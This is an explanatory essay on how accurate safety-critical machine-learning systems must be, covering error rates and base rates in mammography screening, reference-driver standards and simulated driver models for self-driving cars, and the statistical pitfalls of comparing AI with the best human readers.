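# How accurate a machine-learning system must be when its errors can kill

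## What an accuracy bar is

An accuracy bar is the minimum performance that a machine-learning system must show before people rely on it. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use them in self-driving cars, software that reads medical scans and aircraft warning equipment, where a wrong output can kill someone. Regulators, manufacturers, doctors and the families of crash victims disagree about how high the bar should be.

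An accuracy bar sets how many errors a system may make, of what kind and in what circumstances. Nobody can sensibly set it at perfection. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the point that every system carries some risk, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level society will tolerate. That level varies with the use. People accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. A machine-learning system will still make some errors, because a trained model's outputs are statistical estimates and engineers cannot find where it will fail by reading through its millions of parameters.

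Many bars in public use specify none of this. Axios reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) that the working standard for driverless cars in the United States is to be better than a human driver, and that without federal rules each company decides for itself when it has met that standard.

### Two ways to be wrong

Breast cancer screening offers good real numbers, and the same arithmetic serves for a pedestrian detector. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, collected 1,843,591 digital mammograms that US clinics took between 2011 and 2018. Human radiologists read them. Doctors found cancer within a year in 11,212 cases, or 6.1 per 1,000. Scaled down to 10,000 examinations, the radiologists' record looks like this:

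| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist flags the image | 53 caught | 974 false alarms | 1,027 |
| Radiologist clears the image | 8 missed hazards | 8,965 correctly left alone | 8,973 |
| Total | 61 | 9,939 | 10,000 |

A missed hazard, or false negative, is a real danger or disease that the reader or the machine fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning when there is no hazard. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards caught, here 53 of 61 (87.6% in the full data, before rounding to whole cases). Specificity is the share of harmless cases not flagged, here 8,965 of 9,939 (90.2%). The base rate is the share of the system's cases that are real hazards, here 61 in 10,000.

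All of these figures depend on the rule used to decide the correct answer for each case. In this study, a miss is a clear reading followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months and before the next screening, so the 8 misses may include tumours that no reader could have seen on the day.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from only one column of the table, so neither changes merely because the hazard becomes rarer or more common. The share of alarms that are correct does change. Of the 1,027 flagged images, only 53 show cancer, about one in nineteen. If the same radiologists read 10,000 images, half of them showing cancer, they would catch 4,380 of the 5,000 cancers and raise 490 false alarms, so nine alarms in ten would be right. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, report that studies submitted for regulatory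 approval commonly contain about 50% diseased cases, mainly to keep the studies to a manageable size. A hospital where cancer is much rarer will find that a much smaller share of its alarms are right than in such a study.

Most models produce a score rather than a plain yes or no, and someone picks a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts or raises an alarm. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) shows the same model at three thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.97 brings fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and lowering it to 0.02 does the reverse. A buyer therefore learns very little from a sensitivity quoted without its matching specificity, since anyone can raise one by giving up some of the other. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and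 can be calculated with a formula.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right. Most people have this figure in mind when they ask how good a system is, but it is close to useless for rare hazards.

If 6 cases in 1,000 are cancer, a detector that never flags anything is 99.4% accurate, even though it misses every cancer. The radiologists in the table catch 53 of 61 cancers but are only 90.2% accurate, because each of their 974 false alarms lowers accuracy as much as a missed cancer would. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy alone would therefore pick the detector.

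Isaksen and colleagues make the same point with a "Blind Cardiologist" who cannot see the heart traces but knows that about 2% of people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This doctor reaches 96.1% accuracy by diagnosing it in a random 2% of patients.

A lower accuracy figure has the same problem. Suppose a vendor advertises a mammography tool as "95% accurate", which means 500 errors on 10,000 ordinary examinations. The claim would be true if the tool caught all 61 cancers and raised 500 false alarms, which would be far better than the radiologists did. It would also be true if the tool missed all 61 and raised 439 false alarms.

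Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, drops to 50% for the silent detector. But it gives a percentage point of each equal weight, which is a judgement about lives that somebody ought to make openly. Stating both error rates is safer. US regulators lean that way. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical devices that use AI refers to sensitivity, specificity and the raw counts of true and false results, among other measures.

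Percentages also need a unit. Gizmodo said human drivers avoid crashes 99.999819% of the time, and concluded that a self-driving car needs nearly "six nines" of reliability. That percentage equals about 1.8 crashes per million units, and the crash rate would be very different if the unit were a mile, a trip or a second.

### The four parts of a complete bar

An accuracy bar must specify a measure, a comparison, a set of conditions and a level of confidence if two people are to reach the same verdict with it.

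The measure consists of the errors to count and the unit for counting them, such as missed cancers per 100 cancers or injuries per million miles.

An accuracy bar is the number a system must meet, and it can be comparative or absolute. A comparative bar is based on human performance. The best-known example is positive risk balance, which requires a computer driver to cause no more harm than human drivers do, and ideally less. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German government ethics commission of 2017. An absolute bar is a fixed number. Aviation, for example, allows a failure with only minor effects up to once per thousand flight hours.

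Anyone who sets an absolute number must explain why society should tolerate that much harm and no more. A comparative number can be justified by current practice, but it changes when practice does. Onega and colleagues found that radiologists using digital breast tomosynthesis, which was then replacing ordinary digital mammography, had a specificity of 92.2%, against 90.2% with the older images, at about the same sensitivity. An AI tool that matched the false-alarm rate of radiologists using the older images would therefore fall short of those using the newer ones. Christoph Lee, a radiologist on the study, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that developers of such tools would have to revise their goals accordingly.

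The bar applies only under specified conditions. For a vehicle, these are its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, hours and weather in which its makers designed it to work and regulators allow it to. Differences in conditions can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A mediocre driver who stayed on the turnpike could therefore look several times safer than a good one on the back roads.

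Confidence is how sure we must be, after the test, that the system meets the number. The 10,000 examinations in the table contain only 61 cancers, and catching 53 of them is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 76% to 93%. Onega and colleagues studied 11,212 cancers and could narrow the range to 86.3% to 88.8%.

With all four parts specified, "95% accurate" might become the following bar. The tool must catch at least 87.6% of the cancers that doctors diagnose within 12 months and raise false alarms on at most 9.8% of healthy examinations (measure). US radiologists who read digital mammograms between 2011 and 2018 had these rates (comparison). The test must use consecutive screening examinations from the clinics that will install the tool, with about 6 cancers per 1,000 (conditions). The 95% confidence intervals for both rates must lie entirely within these limits (confidence).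 People can still object to this bar, for instance because it asks the tool only to match an average reader, but they can now object to a specific requirement.

### The model and the system around it

Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers tend to start from very different accuracy figures. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates of about one in a billion (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The committee thought statistical learning alone could not close that gap.

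However, the first figure is normally the share of single predictions the model gets right, such as images it labels correctly, while the second is the rate at which a finished system fails in use, typically per hour. How one relates to the other depends on everything the designers build around the model.

Pai (2025) works through an aviation example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if they are about to pass one. The safety target allows the system to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The model can miss up to 10% of individual images and still meet this target, because the system examines twelve images of each sign and needs to recognise it in only six. If errors are independent, the model misses seven or more of the twelve about 5 times in 100,000, which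 is well within the target.

The example assumes that the looks are independent. Fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, and then twelve looks are little better than one. The example still shows why the model and the system have separate accuracy bars, and why nobody can judge whether 90% is good or bad for a model without knowing the rest of the system.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in production, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A tank with thinner walls and a pressure relief valve can be safer. Similarly, better accuracy makes mistakes rarer but doesn't change what happens after one. The chapter adds that accidents also happen when every part works as specified, because the parts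 interact in unforeseen ways or people use the system outside the setting it was made for.

### The strict rule

A strict answer to how good is good enough is that the machine must beat the best human in the worst conditions. *Safety First, Always*, by Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by people whose loved ones were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposes a similar policy called the Gain & Guard Rule. Regulators would withhold full commercial deployment from driverless cars until they have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers on average, and are no worse than humans in any single operating domain. This rule compares the cars with human drivers in general and requires a large margin over them, whereas the strict rule uses the best human and sets no margin.

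The strict rule is the conclusion of an argument with three premises:

1. The right comparison is a skilled person.
2. The hardest conditions decide.
3. A missed hazard is worse than a false alarm.

The last premise specifies what the machine has to be better at, which the slogan does not. The machine should catch more hazards than the best human does, even if it raises more false alarms. The rule is still incomplete as an accuracy bar because it doesn't specify how much better the machine must be or how confident we must be that it is better. Each premise also needs its own defence, since a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

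An accuracy bar can be set at the performance of a skilled person. In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), Families for Safe Streets argues that matching human drivers sets the bar "far too low" because human driving causes the deaths the technology ought to prevent. Social Impact Review's *Problematic AI* takes the opposite view and recommends comparison with "the average, normal person" rather than an all-knowing sage who does not exist. Defenders of the skilled-person bar have to explain why a machine that is better than the people it would replace, but worse than the best of them, should not be used yet. They also have to show that the best people can be identified by measurement. The radiologist who misses the fewest cancers need not be the one who raises the fewest false alarms, and a short record of good results may be luck. The comparison also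 has to suit the task. Isaksen and colleagues point out that measuring an AI against radiologists who look for structural heart disease on chest X-rays means little when the accepted test is a cardiologist's reading of an ultrasound scan.

**The hardest conditions.** Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh's audience that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. That worry supports the strict rule only if good results in easy conditions cannot make up for bad ones in hard conditions, even where total harm falls. The rule must also specify which conditions count. A system that refuses to operate in snow has no record in snow, and Pappas noted that safety engineers routinely restrict a system's domain to get the performance they need. Finally, the results must be measurable.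 *Ten Times Safer* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, raises this objection to the Guard half of the Gain & Guard Rule: Americans suffer roughly one road death per hundred million vehicle-miles, and the more finely a regulator divides the record by place and weather, the harder it becomes to tell a dangerous system from an unlucky one.

**Misses over false alarms.** The premise that misses are worse than false alarms needs a number, how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hazard, and a reason to accept that number for the task. Almost everyone agrees that an undetected tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan, but that ranking alone doesn't rule out a detector that always sounds. Such a detector would catch all 61 cancers in the table, with higher sensitivity than any radiologist, and send 9,939 healthy women for follow-up. The number depends on the task because a car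 braking hard for a shadow on a busy motorway is a different sort of mistake from a letter asking a patient to come back. The premise also has to hold after people have lived with the alarms for a while, when drivers may have switched the system off and doctors may have started ignoring it.

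## Which driver the machine is compared with

A driverless car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. A safety standard for driving must therefore name a reference driver, the person or model of a person whose performance the machine must match. Lawyers, regulators and engineers have proposed five, ranging from the ordinary motorist to an imaginary driver who brakes before anyone could know of a hazard. The "best human" of the strict rule is not among them, partly because nobody knows how to identify that person.

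### The average driver and the blameless driver

Researchers calculate the average driver's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in an area by the miles people drove there, so the rate covers everyone on the road. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, includes in this average people who have the skills but do not always take care, and people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Crash records make the average driver the easiest reference driver to measure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, uses a version of this average when it reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the Gain & Guard Rule requires a tenfold improvement on the average driver.

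Bad drivers raise this average considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that impaired and distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. If an attentive driver's crash rate is 1, the average is 1.4 (0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 5). A car that crashes 20% less than average has a rate of 1.12, which is still 12% higher than the attentive driver's. Roads would become safer if such cars replaced all drivers, and safer still if they replaced only the impaired and distracted ones. Roads would become more dangerous if the cars replaced mainly attentive drivers.

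The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three safety standards in a four-year review of self-driving vehicles. A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on a more specific standard. In their January 2022 report, the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport minister to publish a standard.

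A standard of never causing a crash through one's own fault is hard to rank for strictness. Most careful people could not promise a lifetime without an at-fault crash. But the standard does not cover crashes that other people cause. A car with a green light could drive at full speed into a lorry that had run the red and still meet the standard, even though an alert driver would have braked. Applying the standard also requires someone to assign blame for every crash.

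A trace of this idea appears in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads since January 2021. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. To decide which collisions were preventable, the drafters needed to compare the system with a driver who does more than avoid blame.

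### The careful and competent driver

This driver is sober, alert and law-abiding, and so is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are not. The UK proposals come closest to defining this driver exactly when they discuss data. Under the proposals, anyone who compares a self-driving car with human drivers should use figures that represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

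Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles with the aims that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. Both aims are useful because, in the invented figures above, a car with a crash rate of 1.12 would fail the first but could meet the second.

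The Act allows a level of safety "equivalent to or higher than" that of the careful and competent driver, so ministers could have set a stricter standard, but they chose not to in the draft principles of June 2026. The department argued that nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent, and that manufacturers had told it they could not measure one. When it asked what such a driver would do, many of the answers matched what people already expect of a careful and competent one. A higher British standard might also add to international requirements, slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits of the cars.

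The argument from definition is weakened by the department's concession that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. The argument from delay is better, but its strength depends on the company. The department cites evidence that Waymo's cars do much better than average drivers, and notes that one operator already compares its system with an ideal human who never gets tired or distracted. A higher standard would hardly delay a company that already met it, but it would delay the others, and the department warns that one operator's results may not carry over to them or to British roads.

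Ministers have no clear public preference to follow. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet it. People in workshops that the department commissioned were more accepting once they understood that the standard was higher than the average driver's. A survey by DG Cities, a UK consultancy, found that an even higher standard could significantly increase support.

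The principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. techUK, a technology trade body that supports the chosen standard, explains in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department must now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text before it takes effect.

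International rules use the same reference driver. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two regulations that The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) called the first global ones for fully autonomous vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States that work under a separate agreement. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules.

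The draft text of Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", that automated driving systems be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the same principle as central to the companion regulation. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months after that notification unless more than a fifth of them object.

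The phrase "general concept" leaves manufacturers a lot of room. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer may build a reference driver, or it may list the behaviours of a careful driver and show that its car has them. Neither approach is presumed better. Two companies could therefore both satisfy the rule while comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

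The UK has defined its standard as a set of behaviours. Its ten draft principles require a vehicle, among other things, to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions and behave predictably. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the whole fleet will be as safe as they are. That inference needs checking, because a machine might pass the same test as a learner and then fail at something no human would get wrong. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive partly because the learner already sees and understands the world as other people do. The department accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks, and the Act requires yearly monitoring of the fleet, which could reveal such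 failures once the cars are on the road. The department refused to add a numerical target because it expects that cars will not have driven enough miles to prove they meet one.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a comparison driver closer to the skilled person of the strict rule. For automated lane-keeping systems, this would be a careful and competent driver who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition identifies good drivers by qualification. A record free of fatal crashes could not identify them, because such crashes are too rare. At the US average of one road death per hundred million miles, about 199 in 200 people who drove 10,000 miles a year for 50 years would have no death on their record.

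### Turning a careful driver into a calculation

Applying Regulation 157 requires deciding whether a careful and competent driver could have avoided a given crash. An annex provides a simulation of that driver for three kinds of emergency: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lane and reveals slower traffic, or the car in front brakes suddenly. Any crash the simulated driver avoids counts as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the crash counts as unpreventable and the system need only reduce the harm. The drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of the crashes classed as unpreventable.

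The annex offers two simulated drivers. Engineers call one of them the Competent and Careful Driver Model, but "fixed-reaction model" is a better description. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how it handles a car that cuts in from the next lane:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and the clock starts.
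2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the strength of gravity, and stays there. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.

Suppose a car starts to cut in 20 metres ahead and holds its speed, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The simulated driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, and in that time the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres to 8.5. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the brakes build up, and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Full braking would need 3.9 more metres to remove the rest, but only 3 are left. The cars collide at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, and the regulation would class the crash as unpreventable.

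The same steps give a general formula. With a closing speed of *v* metres per second and a total reaction time of *t* seconds, the gap in metres that the driver needs is about

*v*(*t* + 0.3) + *v*²/15.2 − 0.1

In the example, this comes to just under 21 metres, and the driver has only 20. With a reaction time of 1.05 seconds, a tenth of a second shorter, it comes to just under 20 metres, so the crash counts as preventable and the manufacturer has to answer for it. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for its values, although Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background to them.

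The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed the other simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) argues that earlier models allowed only two responses, doing nothing or braking fully, and so ignored defensive drivers, who slow down gently to avoid an emergency. The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 metres per second squared while a risk is building and up to 6 when a crash is close.

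### Whether the simulated drivers are careful and competent

Olleja and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Leeds, tested both models on real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The cases came from a US project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving cars fitted with cameras and radar. They excluded cases with poor video, bends or very low speeds, and cases in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking, which left 38. They rebuilt the movements of both cars in a simulator, removed the human driver's braking and let each model take over. When neither the driver nor a model reacted, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

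The human drivers avoided a collision in all 38 cases, and the fixed-reaction model crashed in three. The model braked in 34 cases, and in 27 of those it braked later than the person had. The median delay was half a second. In all three crashes the other car moved across quickly, and the model always takes 1.15 seconds to react, however fast the car is coming.

The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it may brake too readily. It braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

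The sample included only near-crashes, so the model was compared with drivers who had all avoided a crash. This has little effect on the comparison, because only 3 of the 685 recorded events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group drove about as well as average or somewhat worse. If so, the fixed-reaction model did worse than ordinary drivers at a task meant for a careful one. Still, three crashes are few, and the test covered only one kind of emergency.

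The two faults shift the standard in opposite directions. A regulator who relies on the fixed-reaction model could excuse a machine for crashes that ordinary volunteers avoided. With the Fuzzy Safety Model, the regulator could blame a machine for a crash that no careful person would have avoided, because the model had already slowed down for a drift that a human would have considered insignificant. Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on such models until engineers have improved them substantially and checked them against near-crashes as well as everyday driving.

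### The always-attentive driver model

Waymo built its own reference driver model, called NIEON, short for a non-impaired human with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that this driver is never drunk or sleepy and looks ahead through the windscreen throughout the emergency.

The model combines a rule for when the driver responds with a model of how the driver then brakes or steers. The driver has expectations about what other road users will do, and the response time is counted from the moment events contradict them, which Waymo calls surprise. The driver reacts quickly to a sharp surprise, such as the car in front suddenly braking hard, and more slowly when a situation develops gradually. Waymo built the model using recordings of everyday driving. It argues that traditional methods, which ignore urgency, predict reactions that are too slow in fast emergencies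 and too quick in gradual ones. The three crashes of the fixed-reaction model, found by researchers outside the company, support the claim about fast emergencies.

To test its software against the always-attentive model, Waymo reconstructed in simulation fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It put the model and then the software in the place of the person who had to respond. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

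The result is encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software against its own model. The set of crashes may also have been small, because the two percentages are exactly five-eighths and six-eighths. If there were 16 crashes, for example, the software prevented only two more than the model did. Waymo published the method in peer-reviewed papers and says it wanted to try it out, without setting exact requirements.

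The always-attentive model is stricter than the strict rule in one respect, because it never lapses, while even the best living driver sometimes gets tired and looks away. Waymo says that a driver this consistent "simply does not exist in the human population". But the model's reactions imitate those of ordinary attentive people, so a gifted driver who happened to be watching the road might do better in any one emergency. Beating the model is a substantial result, since it means doing better than ordinary people who never lapse, but it doesn't show that a machine can beat the best human at their best.

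### A driver no person could match

The highest standard on the scale is a driver designed to be impossible. *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers, uses this driver to find the most crashes that braking alone could prevent. The driver brakes at 1 g, with no build-up, the instant another car starts to cut in. Solin identified that instant by replaying each crash and marking the first sign of the lane change, already knowing how it would end.

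Solin ran the ideal driver and both models from Regulation 157 on 48 real cut-in crashes from a Volvo Cars database. In the 13 that Solin called frontal, the other car was completely ahead when it started to move over, and the front of the following car hit it.

| Simulated driver | Frontal crashes avoided | Other cut-in crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-reaction model | 5 of 13 | 0 of 33 |
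| Fuzzy Safety Model | 9 of 11 | 0 of 35 |
| Ideal driver | 13 of 13 | 26 of 35 |

The totals differ because Solin excluded runs in which a model braked well before the cut-in began. Both regulatory models failed in every non-frontal crash, largely because they respond only to cars ahead of them.

The ideal driver is useful as an upper limit on what braking can achieve. Even this driver failed to avoid 9 of the 48 crashes, so no amount of braking could satisfy a rule that a car must never crash. Nobody proposes the ideal driver as the standard a machine must meet, and nobody should, because no machine can know from the first few centimetres of movement that a lane change is coming. In the frontal crashes, the result also depends heavily on the choice of simulated driver. The fixed-reaction model would class 5 of 13 as preventable, and the Fuzzy Safety Model 9 of 11. With so few crashes the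 true rates are uncertain, and the 95% ranges of 18% to 65% and 52% to 95% overlap, but a manufacturer would much rather be judged against the first model than the second.

### Caution before the emergency

The fixed-reaction and always-attentive models both apply once an emergency has begun, but good drivers prevent many emergencies by slowing down early. In the example of the car that cuts in 20 metres ahead, a driver who had already slowed by half a metre per second (less than 2 km/h) would need only 19.6 metres to avoid the crash, even with the full 1.15-second reaction. Slowing by that amount helps as much as reacting a tenth of a second faster. In its comparison of driver models, the Joint Research Centre also found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of situations that count as unpreventable.

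On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo presented the crash as evidence of its software's safety benefit, and supporters argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) calls the supporters' claim almost certainly true, but it also reports a reply from Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who wrote with Widen on net risk. Koopman argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the setting. He says such a driver would have seen the double-parked cars and the crossing guard and slowed down before any child appeared.

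Waymo's general answer is that its software is cautious too. In an earlier study of the Chandler crashes, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down to let another car turn across its path. The company used the always-attentive model only for cases in which an emergency arose. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that the software drives cautiously. But the study compares the software with the people who actually crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted. It does not show how many of those crashes a careful person would have prevented in the same way.

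A machine could outperform the always-attentive driver model in every emergency and still drive past a school faster than a good bus driver would. The British behaviour-based principles address this problem better than the reaction models do, because they require a vehicle to anticipate hazards and adapt its driving to the road.

Changing Lanes calls Koopman's benchmark the Professional standard, since people already hold bus and taxi drivers to something like it. One objection it considers is that professional drivers follow no single rule about how cautious to be, so investigators who decide what was reasonable only after a crash can always conclude that the car should have gone slower. The newsletter accepts that engineers need guidance in advance, but answers that the cues at a school gate in the morning are plain to any experienced driver. Aviation and medicine also manage to judge professional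 discretion without treating every bad outcome as a fault.

Changing Lanes is more concerned with the way explanations turn into rules. If a company must justify its car's speed after every serious incident, its explanations may become expectations and then grounds for liability, until the company's safest course is to keep its cars out of busy places. Changing Lanes calls for regulators to declare in advance that an incident in a complex setting does not in itself prove fault. It gives less weight to the complaint that investigators can inspect a machine's reasoning but not a person's, since they would inspect the person's too if they could.

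Changing Lanes finds the objection about delay the hardest to dismiss, and it is also the strongest part of the British government's case. While a car that is safer than the average driver waits for approval, people keep driving the same miles, and some of them are drunk or exhausted. The newsletter replies that this argument would justify approving any car that beats the average, however it behaved around children, and that no regulator would accept that. This is a good argument against treating the average driver as a sufficient bar, but waiting would still do harm, and how much depends on how long a company would need to add the missing caution.

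Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements for extra caution where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours, active construction sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. Regulators could test these requirements in advance, much as they test whether a car keeps to the speed limit. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and investigators would judge whether it drove carefully enough. The strict rule could then define its skilled person fairly exactly for school zones and construction sites, as someone who reacts at least as well as the always-attentive model and approaches at the speed a professional would choose. The rule is harder to define for ordinary streets because nobody has yet specified that speed for them.

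## Comparing a medical system with its best readers

The best human should be easier to identify in medicine than on the road, because hundreds of radiologists can read the same scans, and biopsies or later follow-up can show who was right. The strict rule could then require the machine to beat the radiologist with the highest score. But the highest score nearly always overstates that radiologist's skill, and the diagnoses used as correct answers often come from the same doctors the machine is supposed to beat.

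### Luck at the top of the table

Suppose 20 radiologists each read 100 scans that show cancer, and each catches 80% of cancers in the long run. Chance typically moves a score by about 4 points either way (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), so on average the highest of the 20 scores will be about 87 and the lowest about 72. A regulator who required 87% would be setting a standard that no one in the group could sustain, because even the top scorer would be expected to catch only 80 of another 100 cancers.

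A machine that truly catches 84% of cancers is better than all 20 radiologists, but on the same test it would usually score lower than the top-scoring radiologist and so fail.

Longer records help, though slowly. If each reader's record covered 1,000 cancers, the top reader would score about 82%. Britain's National Health Service requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*). At the US rate of about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a reader doing that minimum would see 30 cancers a year and need more than 30 years to reach 1,000.

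Radiologists differ in skill, so a top score partly reflects skill and partly luck. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and luck alone would produce one of 4, then skill accounts for a standard deviation of 3, because 5² = 4² + 3². Skill makes up 9/25 of the variance, so someone who scores 89% in a group that averages 80% probably has a true rate of about 83%. It is fairer to choose the best reader on one set of scans and measure that person's accuracy on another.

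Taib and colleagues had a commercial AI system read 600 difficult cases that 1,258 NHS readers had faced in ten quality-control tests of 60 cases each. About 700 people took each test, which contained about 32 breasts with cancer, and the average reader caught 87.5% of them. If all readers were equally good and all cancers equally hard to see, about ten people per test would have caught every cancer by luck, a score no machine could beat. The researchers compared the AI with the average reader rather than the best ones. At its maker's recommended threshold, the AI caught 88.7% of the cancers, about the same as the average reader, and correctly cleared 87.4% of the healthy breasts, compared with the readers' 79.2%.

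Choosing the best machine inflates results in the same way. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled the accuracy of many systems, and their first draft used the best performer from a study that had tested several. They switched to the middle one after peer review. The study's AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.922. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a random healthy scan. Guessing gives 0.5.)

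### Which reader sets the bar

Averages are less affected by luck, which is one reason researchers usually compare a machine with the typical specialist. Radboudumc (2019), a Dutch university hospital, reported that an AI system had an AUC of 0.840, against an average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The system did better than 62 of the radiologists (61.4%), and the other 39 did at least as well as the system. That was a respectable result for 2019, but it falls far short of the strict rule, even if some of the 39 were lucky.

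The comparison was also artificial. It used past studies in which radiologists read sets of test cases, and the researchers noted that performance in real screening needed further study. The AI had no access to a woman's earlier mammograms, which radiologists use in practice to check for changes.

Most European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. When they disagree, other readers decide in a step called arbitration, and some clinics also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. A machine that only matches one reader would therefore find fewer cancers than these programmes do now. Two readers with arbitration are probably the most useful version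 of "the best human" for screening, since such teams already exist and have a long enough record to measure. Most US clinics, however, use a single reader.

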